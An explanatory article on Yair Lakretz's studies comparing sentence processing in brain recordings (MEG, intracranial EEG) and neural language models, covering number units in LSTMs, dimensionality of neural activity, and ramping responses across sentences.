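# Yair Lakretz's studies of sentence comprehension in brain recordings and language models

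## Lakretz's question, the recordings and the models

Yair Lakretz is a neuroscientist in Paris who studies how brains and artificial neural networks process language. He is a research scientist with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and heads the Linguae-NeuroAI team at the Laboratoire de Sciences Cognitives et Psycholinguistique (LSCP). He is also a fellow of the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research. According to his biography there, he began in mathematics and physics, then took a master's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in neuroscience. Before joining the LSCP, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the ICM, a brain research institute in Paris, and at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging centre south of the city where Stanislas Dehaene runs the Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit. Dehaene remains a close collaborator, as do Jean-Rémi King, who specialises in reading information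 out of brain recordings, and Théo Desbordes, who wrote his doctoral thesis on how the brain combines word meanings.

Lakretz mostly studies how a network of neurons, living or artificial, holds the words of a sentence and combines them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", four words earlier, and the singular "cabinet" comes in between. Readers have to remember that the subject is plural until they reach the verb, and disregard "cabinet". The brain stores this information imperfectly. People sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is", and they make such mistakes more often when the noun in the middle differs in number from the subject.

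The same problem arises for a language model, a neural network trained to predict words from the words around or before them. Such a network is made of units, each of which computes one number. The first network Lakretz analysed had 1,300 units in its two main layers, so after every word it produced a list of 1,300 numbers, called its activation vector. The vector depends on the whole sentence so far, not just the latest word, so "bank" produces a different vector after "river" than after "savings". *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* describes vectors of this kind as a way to compress context into numbers.

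A few hundred sensors around a person's head also give a list of numbers at each moment. The term "activation vector" covers this list too, and the same mathematics applies to it, although a sensor is very different from a unit in a model.

### What the instruments measure

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure, millisecond by millisecond, the magnetic fields produced by the combined activity of many neurons. It needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can take part, and the sensors cover the whole head at once. MEG is much better evidence about when something happens in the brain than about where. *Improving spatial localization in MEG inverse imaging by leveraging intersubject anatomical differences* explains that the possible sources far outnumber the sensors and that different arrangements of sources can produce the same field, so extra sensors alone would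 not settle where a signal came from. The sensors also sit roughly 3 cm from the cortex, according to *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research*, and at that distance two neighbouring sources that point the same way look like one.

Intracranial EEG gets around this by recording from inside the skull. The patients have epilepsy that drugs do not control, and surgeons implant electrodes on or in the brain to find where the seizures begin. Patients stay in hospital with the implants for a few days to three weeks (Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*), and some agree to listen to or read sentences during that time. According to Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, an ordinary contact picks up the summed activity of some 3–5 mm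 of cortex, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 to 100 times higher than in scalp EEG. They also note that doctors choose the electrode sites for medical reasons, so coverage is patchy and differs from patient to patient, and that epilepsy may have altered the tissue or may contaminate the signal.

Some of these electrodes have microwires at the tip, thin enough to pick up the electrical pulses of individual neurons. They provide the most detailed recordings available in a living person, and Lakretz has taken part in a study of sentences that used them. But they sample only a few cells in a handful of patients, wherever the surgeons needed to reach. Functional MRI (fMRI), by contrast, covers the whole brain and locates activity well, but it tracks blood oxygen, which changes too slowly to follow a sentence word by word.

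### Decoding and encoding

To learn about language from brain recordings, researchers have to relate them to what the person saw or heard. King, Gwilliams and colleagues (2018) define two ways to do this in *Encoding and Decoding Neuronal Dynamics*. Decoding goes from brain activity to what the person saw or heard, and encoding goes the other way.

Suppose volunteers read 400 nouns, half singular ("boy") and half plural ("boys"), while MEG sensors record their brain activity. To decode grammatical number, a researcher trains a classifier on 300 of the recordings to predict whether the noun was singular or plural from the readings of all the sensors at, say, 300 milliseconds after the noun appears. The researcher then tests the classifier on the other 100 recordings. If it gets 65 of them right, where guessing would get about 50, the sensors carried some information about number at that moment.

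An encoding model takes one sensor and runs the other way. It is a regression, for instance:

predicted reading = *a* + *b* × (1 if plural, 0 if singular) + *c* × (number of letters)

The researcher fits *a*, *b* and *c* on the 300 recordings and checks how closely the predictions match the sensor's readings on the remaining 100. The last term accounts for word length, since plural nouns tend to be longer and the classifier might have succeeded on length alone. With both features in the regression, the researcher can test whether grammatical number improves the prediction beyond what length explains.

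A researcher can use a language model's activation vector as the features instead of choosing them by hand. The regression then has one weight for each number in the vector. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports such an analysis of intracranial recordings, with a separate regression for every combination of electrode, time delay and model layer.

Neither direction shows that the brain uses the information. King and colleagues point out that a feature can be linearly related to a signal that no neuron uses. Pohl (2026) likewise distinguishes a response that is sensitive to a feature from one that is functional, meaning that later stages of processing depend on it. To test whether a response is functional, researchers would have to remove the activity and see what stops working. They can rarely do this in a person, but can do it easily in an artificial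 network.

### What small networks suggested about people

Lakretz's route to the brain began with an experiment of that kind. For Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, the subject was a network that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. Nobody had taught it grammar. It was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries its internal state forward to the next. The particular design, long short-term memory (LSTM), gives each unit a memory cell whose content *C* changes at word *t* by this rule:

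*C*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) × *C*(*t*−1) + *i*(*t*) × *new*(*t*)

Here *f* is the "forget gate" and *i* is the "input gate", and both lie between 0 and 1. When *f* is near 1 and *i* is near 0, the cell keeps its old content and adds little from the incoming word. When the values are reversed, it drops the old content and stores the new.

Lakretz and colleagues tested the network on subject-verb agreement. After "the boys near the car", it passed if it gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets". They then fixed the activation of each of the 1,300 units at zero, one unit at a time, and reran the test. When a noun of the other number came between subject and verb, only two units made a large difference. Without the first, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Without the second, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars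 greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. The first unit tracked plural subjects and the second tracked singular ones. Accuracy on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" stayed high when either unit was removed, because other units also registered number, though only that of the latest noun.

To find out what controlled when the two number units held their stored value, the team looked for units that tracked sentence structure. They found one, unit 1150, whose activity stayed high from the subject to its verb and then dropped sharply. Its connections to the two number units were exceptionally strong. While it was active, it pushed their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which by the rule above protects a stored value from "car". The removal experiment provides better evidence for the role of the two number units than decoding alone could. The evidence that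 unit 1150 controls them comes from its connections and timing, though the team did show that removing the structure-tracking units together hurt agreement.

*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) presents the hypothesis that people rely on a similar small circuit. Its example is "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away," a sentence that almost nobody can follow. The subjects and verbs pair up as mouse–bit, cat–chased and dog–ran. The words in the first pair are adjacent, so the short-lived units can handle them. "Dog" is separated from its verb by most of the sentence, so it occupies the long-distance circuit and leaves no room there for "cat". On this account, human comprehension breaks down because the long-distance mechanism is specialised and can hold very little at once, and having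 more general-purpose neurons would not help.

Some support for this comes from English speakers, who tend to accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which lacks a verb for the nurse, the middle subject. However, an older theory, Dependency Locality Theory, also predicts the most difficulty at the middle verb. It holds that a link between two words is harder to process the more people, things and events lie between them, and that this difficulty peaks at "chased". So the missing-verb effect doesn't favour either account. The network account has the advantage that its limit arose from training on ordinary text, without anyone building it in.

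*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020; revised 2021) compared networks and people more directly, on the same kinds of sentence, this time in Italian. The researchers examined 20 networks, identical except for their random starting values, and again found that a very small number of units carried grammatical number over a distance. They also tested 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word every half second and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. The hard cases placed one long dependency inside another, as in "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid..." If those few units are already holding the number of "sons", the number of "girl" should be lost before "loves".

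It did in the networks. When the two subjects differed in number, the networks did worse than chance on the inner verb because they usually gave it the number of the outer subject. When the two dependencies came one after the other ("The son says that the friend next to the boy knows..."), the networks made almost no errors.

The students resembled the networks up to a point. A difference in number between the subjects did more harm at the inner verb than at the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject, and this was the first thing the team had predicted. The second prediction was that the harm would grow when the inner dependency became longer, and the data did not confirm it. Nor did people fall below chance on the hardest sentences, though they were only just above it. (The two error rates are not quite the same thing, either: the networks chose between verb forms,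 while the students had to spot a wrong one.)

Lakretz and colleagues suggest that networks and people may differ in degree, with networks able to carry one long dependency and people two. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment did not include sentences with three long dependencies. A strict version of the 2020 hypothesis, with room for only one long dependency, does not fit the students' results. A looser version, in which people also rely on a small, specialised store, could still be true.

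The networks were tiny by later standards, and developers have since moved to transformers, which can consult all the earlier words directly instead of compressing them into one running state. Lakretz, Desbordes, Hupkes and Dehaene soon began studying transformers too. Their 2021 paper, listed in Unicog's *Selected publications of Théo Desbordes*, is titled *Causal transformers perform below chance on recursive nested constructions, unlike humans*. It concerns the transformers of 2021, and we can infer little from it about current ones.

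The predictions about the brain are less dated because they do not depend on LSTMs being good language models. Lakretz, Dehaene and King called their networks "toy models" and warned that one unit might correspond to more than a million neurons, so researchers should not look for a single "plural cell". They did expect some brain regions to stay active from a subject to its verb, as unit 1150 does. Lakretz is still pursuing the question, and *CRCNS*, his project summary for the French research agency ANR, describes plans for fMRI and intracranial recordings while people process sentences with long dependencies.

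### Two ways to compare a brain with a model

The search for activity like that of unit 1150 follows a general strategy in which researchers pick a signature, some measurable property of the activity, and look for it separately in the brain and in the model. This doesn't require matching sensors to units. *Dimensionality and Ramping* (Desbordes, Lakretz and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with two signatures, one in the geometry of the activity and one in its time course. Researchers have to choose the signature beforehand, and it should be one that would be absent if the words were not being combined. Otherwise the brain and the model could share it for unrelated reasons.

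The other strategy is to predict one system from the other, usually with an encoding model that maps activation vectors to brain responses. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, did this for 102 people reading sentences and found that the middle layers of transformers gave the best predictions. Researchers do not need to guess the relevant property in advance, because the regression can use anything in the vector. For the same reason, the score alone cannot show why a prediction succeeds. The brain and the model may both combine words into meanings, or they may both respond to how common a word is.

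## Does brain activity become more varied as a sentence gains meaning?

The geometric signature studied in *Dimensionality and Ramping* was dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which activation vectors vary across sentences. Desbordes and colleagues expected it to rise over the course of a sentence because each meaningful word adds complexity to the meaning a reader has to represent.

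To separate meaning from grammar, they wrote ordinary sentences and closely matched jabberwocky sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with meaningless pseudowords. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's poem, in which "slithy toves" did "gyre and gimble in the wabe". A reader can tell that toves are things and that gyring is something they did, without knowing what either word means. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) gives a Dutch example from another experiment, "Lalve wanzen botren raasjes en de reeve rorden brargen sponken", where "en" (and) and "de" (the) are real words and a computer program made up the rest.

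Eleven patients with implanted electrodes, five men and six women, read both kinds of sentence while the team recorded MEG and intracranial EEG simultaneously. Differences between the two recordings therefore could not be due to a patient paying more attention in one session than in another.

The team also gave the sentences to three language models, which Dehaene (2023) lists in *La représentation vectorielle du langage*, a lecture at the Collège de France. The team trained two of them itself, an LSTM and a causal transformer, which uses only the text before the current point. Both process text character by character, so they handle a pseudoword as a string of letters, like any other word. The third was a transformer pretrained elsewhere. It was bidirectional, meaning that it uses the words on both sides. If a researcher gives such a model a whole sentence at once, its vector for the first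 word already depends on the last. To see meaning build up, the researcher has to feed in "The", then "The friend", then "The friend of", and so on.

### Why meaning might need more directions

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a brain that understands them has to represent who did what as well as which words appeared. Nobody knows how neurons do this. Dehaene's lecture presents a hypothesis that draws on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in which the brain binds each word to its role in the sentence. Each word has a vector, and so does each role, such as subject or object. Binding multiplies every number in the role's vector by every number in the word's vector, an operation that mathematicians call the tensor product and write as ⊗. The vector for the sentence is the sum of the products:

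"John loves Mary" = subject ⊗ John + verb ⊗ loves + object ⊗ Mary

This example leaves out the verb to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for subject, (0, 1) for object, (2, 3) for John and (5, 1) for Mary. For "John loves Mary", subject ⊗ John is (2, 3, 0, 0) and object ⊗ Mary is (0, 0, 5, 1), which add up to (2, 3, 5, 1). "Mary loves John" gives (5, 1, 2, 3), so the two sentences have different vectors.

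Across a hundred sentences about different people, the vectors after the subject differ only in their first two numbers, because the last two are still zero. After the object, they differ in all four, so dimensionality has risen from two to four. A jabberwocky sentence has the roles but no meanings to fill them, so dimensionality should rise less.

There is some evidence that neurons can store things in this way. Dehaene describes an experiment by Liping Wang's group, which recorded 5,325 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques while the animals remembered short sequences of locations. The activity for each location varied within its own two-dimensional plane, with the second plane almost at right angles to the first, so a memory of three locations took up about six dimensions. This makes the hypothesis about sentences more plausible, but it also causes a problem for the test, because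 dimensionality grew with every item even though the monkeys only had to remember the locations in order.

### From a cloud of points to a number

To measure dimensionality, a researcher picks a moment, say 400 milliseconds after the third word appears, and collects each sentence's activation vector at that moment. With 300 sensors, each vector is a point in a space with 300 axes, and the sentences together form a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The variance along each of these principal axes, written λ, measures how spread out the sentences are along it.

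Real data spread out at least slightly along nearly every axis, so it isn't much use just to count them. The participation ratio gives more weight to the wide ones:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the axes". Suppose there are four axes, with variances 4, 4, 1 and 1. The variances add up to 10, and 10 squared is 100. Their squares are 16, 16, 1 and 1, which add up to 34. The participation ratio is 100/34, or about 2.9.

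| Variances along the four axes | (Σλ)² | Σλ² | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 100 | 34 | 2.9 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 82 | 1.2 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The total variance is 10 in every row, but the rows differ in how evenly it is spread across the axes. A stronger response alone does not raise the ratio, because multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

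Another estimator that starts from the principal axes counts how many axes are needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 80%. In *Effective dimensionality tracks the time-varying accessibility of input features during speech comprehension*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues describe the 2023 measure as the linear dimension of the broadband voltage signal. That description fits the participation ratio and the 80% count equally well.

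### Higher, and perhaps rising

Desbordes and colleagues found that dimensionality was higher for normal sentences than for jabberwocky, both in the language models and in the brain recordings. Their hypothesis, however, was that dimensionality would rise from word to word. Dehaene reports in his slides that it also grows over the course of the sentence, and Cheng and colleagues summarise the brain result in the same way.

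Either finding could hold without the other. Normal sentences might have higher dimensionality from their first content word and then stay level. Or dimensionality might rise equally in both kinds of sentence, in which case the cause would have to be something they share, such as grammar or the number of words. A gap that widens with each content word would best support the hypothesis. Desbordes and colleagues sum up their result as "increasing dimensionality with meaning", which could describe any of these patterns except the equal rise.

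Dehaene's slides also include in the comparison a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Its activity can still become more varied as more words go in, so researchers need this baseline before they can attribute a rise in a trained model to what it has learned.

### Word meanings or sentence meanings?

Even outside a sentence, real words such as "boat", "anger" and "seventeen" bring very different things to mind, while pseudowords such as "wanzen" and "raasjes" bring up little. *From Language to Language-ish* notes that jabberwocky lacks both the meanings of individual words and the meaning that comes from combining them. So normal sentences could have higher dimensionality just because their individual words have meanings, without any semantic composition.

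There is evidence for an effect of this kind. Cheng and colleagues cite an fMRI study in which words from the participants' native language evoked higher-dimensional activity than words from a language they knew less well. However, I don't think explaining that difference requires sentence-level meaning.

The rise through the sentence is harder to explain away like this. Suppose the brain only added up the vectors of the words so far, without encoding their roles. If the words at each position vary in the same directions, every variance is three times as large after three words as after one, so the participation ratio stays the same. Addition could still produce a rise if nouns and verbs vary in different directions. The ratio could also rise if the brain stored each word separately, as the monkeys stored locations, without combining them.

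Scrambled sentences would help to settle this. The experiment in *From Language to Language-ish* had 80 word lists alongside its 80 normal and 80 jabberwocky sentences. With lists of pseudowords as well, researchers could separate the effects of word meaning and grammar. Imagine that dimensionality came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Real words | Pseudowords |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence | 12 | 6 |
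| In a scrambled list | 9 | 5 |

In the lists, real words add 4. With pseudowords, grammar adds 1. If the two effects added up, normal sentences would reach 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. They reach 12, and the extra 2 would be evidence that readers do something with meaningful words in a sentence that they don't do with word meaning or grammar alone. This would not be conclusive, because effects on a ratio need not add up and people may try to make sense of a list. But comparing only normal sentences with jabberwocky, the top row, gives a gap of 6 that mixes word meaning with composition.

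Studies in this field generally face this difficulty. *How (not) to look for meaning composition in the brain*, a critical review of the experimental designs, notes that researchers have not firmly established any neural correlate of composition.

### Noise, attention and the number of sentences

Noise usually raises dimensionality, since random fluctuations spread in every direction. Adding noise with a variance of 5 to each axis of the cloud with variances 9, 1, 0 and 0 changes the variances to 14, 6, 5 and 5. The participation ratio rises from 1.2 to 3.2, although the sentences differ from one another exactly as before. A weak response therefore looks higher-dimensional than a strong one. If jabberwocky evokes weaker responses, noise would have worked against the result that Desbordes and colleagues found.

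Wandering attention could have contributed to the difference between Jabberwocky and normal sentences. If patients' concentration varies more when they read nonsense, and this shifts their brain activity along a single direction, the dimensionality for Jabberwocky would fall. For example, adding 16 to the first variance of the 4, 4, 1, 1 cloud gives 20, 4, 1 and 1, and lowers the ratio from 2.9 to 1.6. The language models are useful here because they showed the same difference without noisy sensors or lapses of concentration. They don't help with the problem of word meanings, which affects both models and brains.

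The number of sentences also affects measured dimensionality. A small set can make it look too low, because three points always lie in a plane, however many sensors there are. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that all existing measures of global dimensionality are sensitive to the number of rows and columns in the data, which here are sentences and sensors. A fair test therefore needs equal numbers of normal and jabberwocky sentences. For the same reason, a value of 20 from a model with a thousand units is not comparable to a value of 20 from a few hundred sensors. It makes more sense to check whether the difference between normal and jabberwocky sentences has the same direction in the model and the brain.

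### More information, or the same information spread out?

Desbordes and colleagues call what they measure "intrinsic" dimensionality. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use that term for the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point in the cloud. A linear method such as PCA measures embedding dimensionality, the number of straight directions that the cloud occupies. If Cheng and colleagues are right that the 2023 measure was linear, it was an embedding dimensionality by these definitions.

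The intrinsic dimensionality of a set of points can be lower than the number of directions the points occupy. Jazayeri and Ostojic give the example of a ring. One angle specifies any point on it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is one, but a flat ring occupies two directions and a warped ring at least three. Warping the ring can also raise its participation ratio. For points at (cos θ, sin θ), spaced evenly around a flat ring, the two variances are equal and the ratio is 2. Adding a third coordinate, cos 2θ, bends the ring and gives three equal variances and a ratio of 3, even though θ is still the only thing that varies.

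Intrinsic and embedding dimensionality also differ in recordings from real neurons. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe cells that track which way a mouse's head is facing. The cells' activity formed a ring, with the position on the ring matching the direction of the head. A ring has an intrinsic dimensionality of one, but this ring was so twisted that its embedding dimensionality was much larger. They suggest that intrinsic dimensionality reflects what information the neurons carry, and embedding dimensionality reflects how the brain processes it. They also warn that with noisy, incomplete data, both the definition and the estimate of dimensionality depend on the choice of algorithm.

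Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, makes the point with a printed article folded into an origami crane. The paper is still a two-dimensional sheet, but the crane takes up three dimensions. You need the folded shape to find the wings, but have to unfold it to read the text. Perich also gives the example of grid cells, which help rats navigate. PCA put their activity in about six dimensions, while a nonlinear method found that it lay on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. Perich considers both answers valid and worries that arguments over whether activity is "high-dimensional" or "low-dimensional" will distract neuroscientists from what the neurons are doing.

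His warning applies to sentences too. Higher dimensionality might mean that the brain represents more facts about a normal sentence, or that it spreads the same facts over more directions. The second possibility would still be interesting, and Cheng and colleagues illustrate why with red and blue points on a flat sheet, where one colour forms a ring around the other. No straight line separates the two colours, but if the inner points are lifted off the sheet, a flat plane can. A neuron that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs could then distinguish red from blue.

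Cheng and colleagues also describe the opposite process, in which the brain discards irrelevant distinctions and dimensionality falls. This could happen in language, since a reader who has worked out that "kicked the bucket" means "died" no longer needs to represent a bucket. A fall in dimensionality through the sentence could therefore also have been explained as successful composition. But Desbordes and colleagues designed their experiment around a prediction that dimensionality would rise, so the direction of the result tested their hypothesis.

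### Expansion and compression within a word

Cheng and colleagues followed dimensionality over a much shorter time. They used existing recordings from ten epilepsy... 

patients, aged 4 to 19, who watched films on a laptop with 1,688 electrodes between them. From each electrode they took high-gamma power, the strength of the signal between 70 and 150 cycles per second, which roughly follows how fast nearby neurons fire.

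Unusually, each activation vector held 256 successive values from a single electrode, covering a window of an eighth of a second. The participation ratio therefore measured how many ways the short time course at that electrode varied from word to word, rather than how a pattern across many sensors varied from sentence to sentence. The researchers moved the window in 25-millisecond steps, from one second before each word began to one second after.

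At 51 electrodes, about 3% of the total, dimensionality rose and fell within a single word, with a clear peak between 250 and 500 milliseconds after the word began. Most of these electrodes were near the auditory cortex and in the upper temporal lobe. Elsewhere, the time courses varied widely. Dimensionality was higher during speech than during other sounds at 81.8% of electrodes. On average, it was unrelated to the strength of the high-gamma signal.

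To interpret the expansion, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to decode twelve features of each word, including its pitch, length, concreteness and position in the sentence. They then compared the number of features they could decode at each moment with the dimensionality. On average, the two rose and fell together for 71% of the time course. This is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.71 would be, because the analysis searched for stretches where they matched, and neighbouring windows shared four-fifths of their data. Still, it supports the idea that higher dimensionality goes with more information that a simple readout could use.

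That information included pitch and volume, so a rise in dimensionality is not specific to meaning. The jabberwocky comparison partly addresses this problem, since pseudowords also have letters and lengths. The rapid changes within a word also affect how researchers should measure a rise across a sentence. If they compared the second word 100 milliseconds after it appeared with the fifth word at 300 milliseconds, they could mistake the expansion that follows a single word for growth in the sentence's meaning.

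## Three time courses: after each word, across the sentence and at its end

The second hypothesis of the 2023 experiment concerned timing. A reader has to take in each word, hold the meaning of the words so far, and work out what the whole sentence means. Desbordes and colleagues call these processes encoding, maintaining and resolving, and expected each to have its own time course. Encoding should produce a brief response after every word. Maintaining should produce ramping, a signal that grows with each word because there is more to hold. Resolving should produce a response at the end of the sentence, because it can't finish until the last word has arrived.

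Dehaene derives the ramp from the same idea about binding words to roles that predicted rising dimensionality. In the "John loves Mary" example, the vector was (2, 3, 0, 0) after the subject and (2, 3, 5, 1) after the object, so its sum rose from 5 to 11. If those numbers stand for firing rates, activity rose along with dimensionality. But one prediction could hold without the other, since a brain could use more dimensions while keeping its total firing constant.

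### A classifier for every moment

The patients read the sentences one word at a time. For example, they might see "Tired students read long books" or a jabberwocky version made of invented words, "Dorled plimits gank vosty tebs", with a new word every half second. A researcher collects the sensor readings from 300 milliseconds after the second word, for many sentences of both kinds, and trains a classifier on them to tell normal sentences from jabberwocky. Repeating this at every moment gives a curve of the classifier's accuracy over time.

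If the curve stays above chance, the brain may be holding one pattern of activity or passing through a series of different ones. To find out which, the researcher also tests each classifier at all the other moments, a method called temporal generalisation. The results fill a square grid, with training time on one axis and test time on the other, and the original curve runs along the diagonal. According to *GRASP* (Radman, Podmore and colleagues, 2026), Desbordes and colleagues used this method.

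Each job should give a different grid. For encoding, a classifier trained 300 milliseconds after "students" should work again 300 milliseconds after "read" and "long", but fail in the gaps, which leaves a lattice of separate spots. For maintaining, a classifier trained late in the sentence should also work earlier, though less well, and should keep working between words. For resolving, no classifier should succeed until "books" has appeared. Along the diagonal, the accuracies might look like this (the percentages are invented, and guessing gives 50):

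| | 300 ms after "students" | Just before "read" | 300 ms after "long" | Just before "books" | 1 second after "books" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief response | 65 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Ramping | 69 | 69 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Sentence-final | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

The ramping row follows from a simple rule. Suppose the average readings for the two kinds of sentence lie a distance *d* apart, and bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ blurs both equally. The best possible accuracy is then:

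accuracy = Φ(*d* / 2σ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If every word widens the gap by half a standard deviation, accuracy after words one to five is 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and 89%.

In this formula, decoding accuracy depends only on the size of the gap between the two conditions. It would rise in the same way if activity climbed during normal sentences, fell during jabberwocky, or did both. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that brain activity rises during normal sentences.

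### Three patterns, in partly different places

Desbordes and colleagues found all three patterns. The brief response after each word peaked in temporal and parietal areas, at the side and towards the back of the brain. Ramping was typical of the inferior and middle frontal gyri in both hemispheres, two folds on the side of the frontal lobe. The sentence-final pattern appeared in the left superior frontal gyrus, along the top of the frontal lobe, and in the right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

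The regions' roles overlap, and Dehaene's slides describe their dynamics as only "partially different". The evidence for the locations comes from eleven patients, whose electrodes were in different places, and from MEG, which locates activity poorly. The orbitofrontal result in particular needs to be replicated with more patients.

The brief response is the easiest to explain without semantic composition, because a pseudoword differs from a real word even when it stands alone. Woolnough, Donos and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading*, compared unstructured lists of real words with lists of pseudowords. Pseudowords evoked more activity in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes and on the underside of the brain, while real words evoked more activity at the front of the temporal lobe. A classifier could use either difference.

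The sentence-final pattern is hard to tell apart from the peak of a ramp. In Woolnough and colleagues' study, ramping became statistically clear only from the fifth word of eight, although a further analysis suggested that it began at the second. A slightly weaker or noisier ramp might have become detectable only after the last word, and would then have looked like a separate final response. But besides the ramp, Woolnough and colleagues describe a "wrap-up" effect after the final word, which makes the pattern in the 2023 experiment more believable.

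Desbordes and colleagues report that their predictions also held in the language models, including the signatures of encoding, maintaining and resolving. The same analysis works on a model's activation vectors, using position in the text instead of time in milliseconds.

### Does the activity itself rise?

Electrodes inside the skull can settle whether brain activity grows during normal sentences. The usual measure is high-gamma power, the rough guide to neural firing that Cheng and colleagues used, and it shows in which condition activity rises.

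Fedorenko, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Neural correlate of the construction of sentence meaning*, recorded from six epilepsy patients as they read eight-item strings, one item at a time. The strings were sentences ("Steve was late to school because he overslept"), the same words scrambled into lists, jabberwocky sentences, and lists of nonwords. After each string, the patients decided whether a given item had been in it.

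The researchers used half of the data to pick electrodes that responded more to sentences than to nonword lists and whose activity increased from word to word in sentences. Four of the patients had 51 such electrodes between them, well over half of those that met the first criterion. In the other half of the data, activity at these electrodes rose through the sentences in all four patients, but not through the nonword lists. Activity in the two conditions diverged between the second and fourth words. In jabberwocky and word lists, activity rose over the first three items and then declined, perhaps because the readers tried to make sense of the string and gave up.

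Testing on fresh data protects the result from chance fluctuations, but the selection of electrodes still matters. An electrode that responded equally to sentences and nonword lists would have failed the first criterion, so the study can't show how common such electrodes are. The rise was reliably steeper in sentences than in nonword lists or jabberwocky. The comparison with scrambled real words bears most directly on composition, and there the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.054).

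Woolnough and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 36 patients and 2,675 electrodes in the left hemisphere. They also fixed two problems with the materials. Some of the 2016 jabberwocky was almost impossible to parse ("The bralm strurps streff and boins smac nupal"), so readers might have given up on the grammar as well as the meaning. Some word lists also contained grammatical phrases, such as "stood the tied candle".

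This time the difference between sentences and word lists was clear. The researchers sorted 174 active frontal and temporal electrodes into two groups by how their responses to sentences and word lists differed, after allowing for word length and frequency. In 71 electrodes, activity ramped up through sentences relative to lists, although only 23 showed a significant ramp individually. In the other 103, each word evoked more activity in a list than in a sentence, perhaps because context makes a word easier to process. Some electrodes of both kinds sat close together in the same patient, and Woolnough and colleagues think the 2016 results probably blended the two patterns.

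Ramping was much weaker or absent in jabberwocky, even with the clearer grammar. This fits the 2023 decoding result and suggests that the gap between normal and jabberwocky sentences grows at least partly because activity rises in the normal ones. The locations match less well. Woolnough and colleagues found ramping in the left inferior frontal gyrus, as the 2023 experiment did, but also in the left middle temporal gyrus, where it lagged the frontal activity by about 150 milliseconds. They found no significant difference between conditions in the right hemisphere, where they had another 1,472 electrodes, whereas Desbordes and colleagues reported ramping on both sides. Decoding combines many sensors and may pick up differences too small for single electrodes, but the disagreement is unresolved.

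### A drop when a phrase is complete

In *Neurophysiological dynamics of phrase-structure building during sentence processing*, Nelson, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) looked for finer structure within the smooth ramp, which is an average over many sentences. They too recorded high-gamma power while patients read sentences and word lists. At many temporal and frontal sites, activity increased with each word of a sentence but dropped suddenly when the words could be merged into a phrase.

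Dehaene's slides use the example "Ten sad students of Bill Gates". In a simplified count, one piece is waiting after "ten", two after "sad" and three after "students". These three merge into a noun phrase, so the count falls to one. "Of" brings it to two, "Bill" to three and "Gates" to four, and then everything merges again. A completed phrase still has to wait for the rest of its sentence, so activity can fall at each merger but still rise overall. John Hale, a co-author of the study, explained the drop in Medical Xpress' *Team measures effects of sentence structure in the brain* (2017), saying that once the words form a phrase, "you no longer have to remember it".

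This resembles unit 1150 in Lakretz's network, whose activity stayed high from a subject to its verb and then fell sharply. In both cases, activity persists while a piece of grammar is unfinished. But the signal that Nelson and colleagues describe grows with the number of unfinished pieces, while unit 1150 held a steady level.

The evidence for the drop is weaker than the evidence for the ramp. Fedorenko and colleagues saw no substantial decrease at points where a clause was complete. Woolnough and colleagues, whose team included Dehaene, a co-author of the 2017 study, tested directly whether activity depended on the number of open phrases or on phrases closing. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus at first appeared to rise, not drop, when phrases closed. The effect vanished when they controlled for word length and frequency, because phrases in their sentences nearly always closed on rare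 words. The 2017 analysis had separated content words such as "students" from function words such as "of", but had not controlled for word frequency.

This does not refute the earlier finding. Woolnough and colleagues used sentences that were all eight words long and similar in structure, so the number of open phrases rose almost steadily with word position. That would make it hard to distinguish Nelson's account from a simple ramp using those sentences.

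### What else could grow from word to word?

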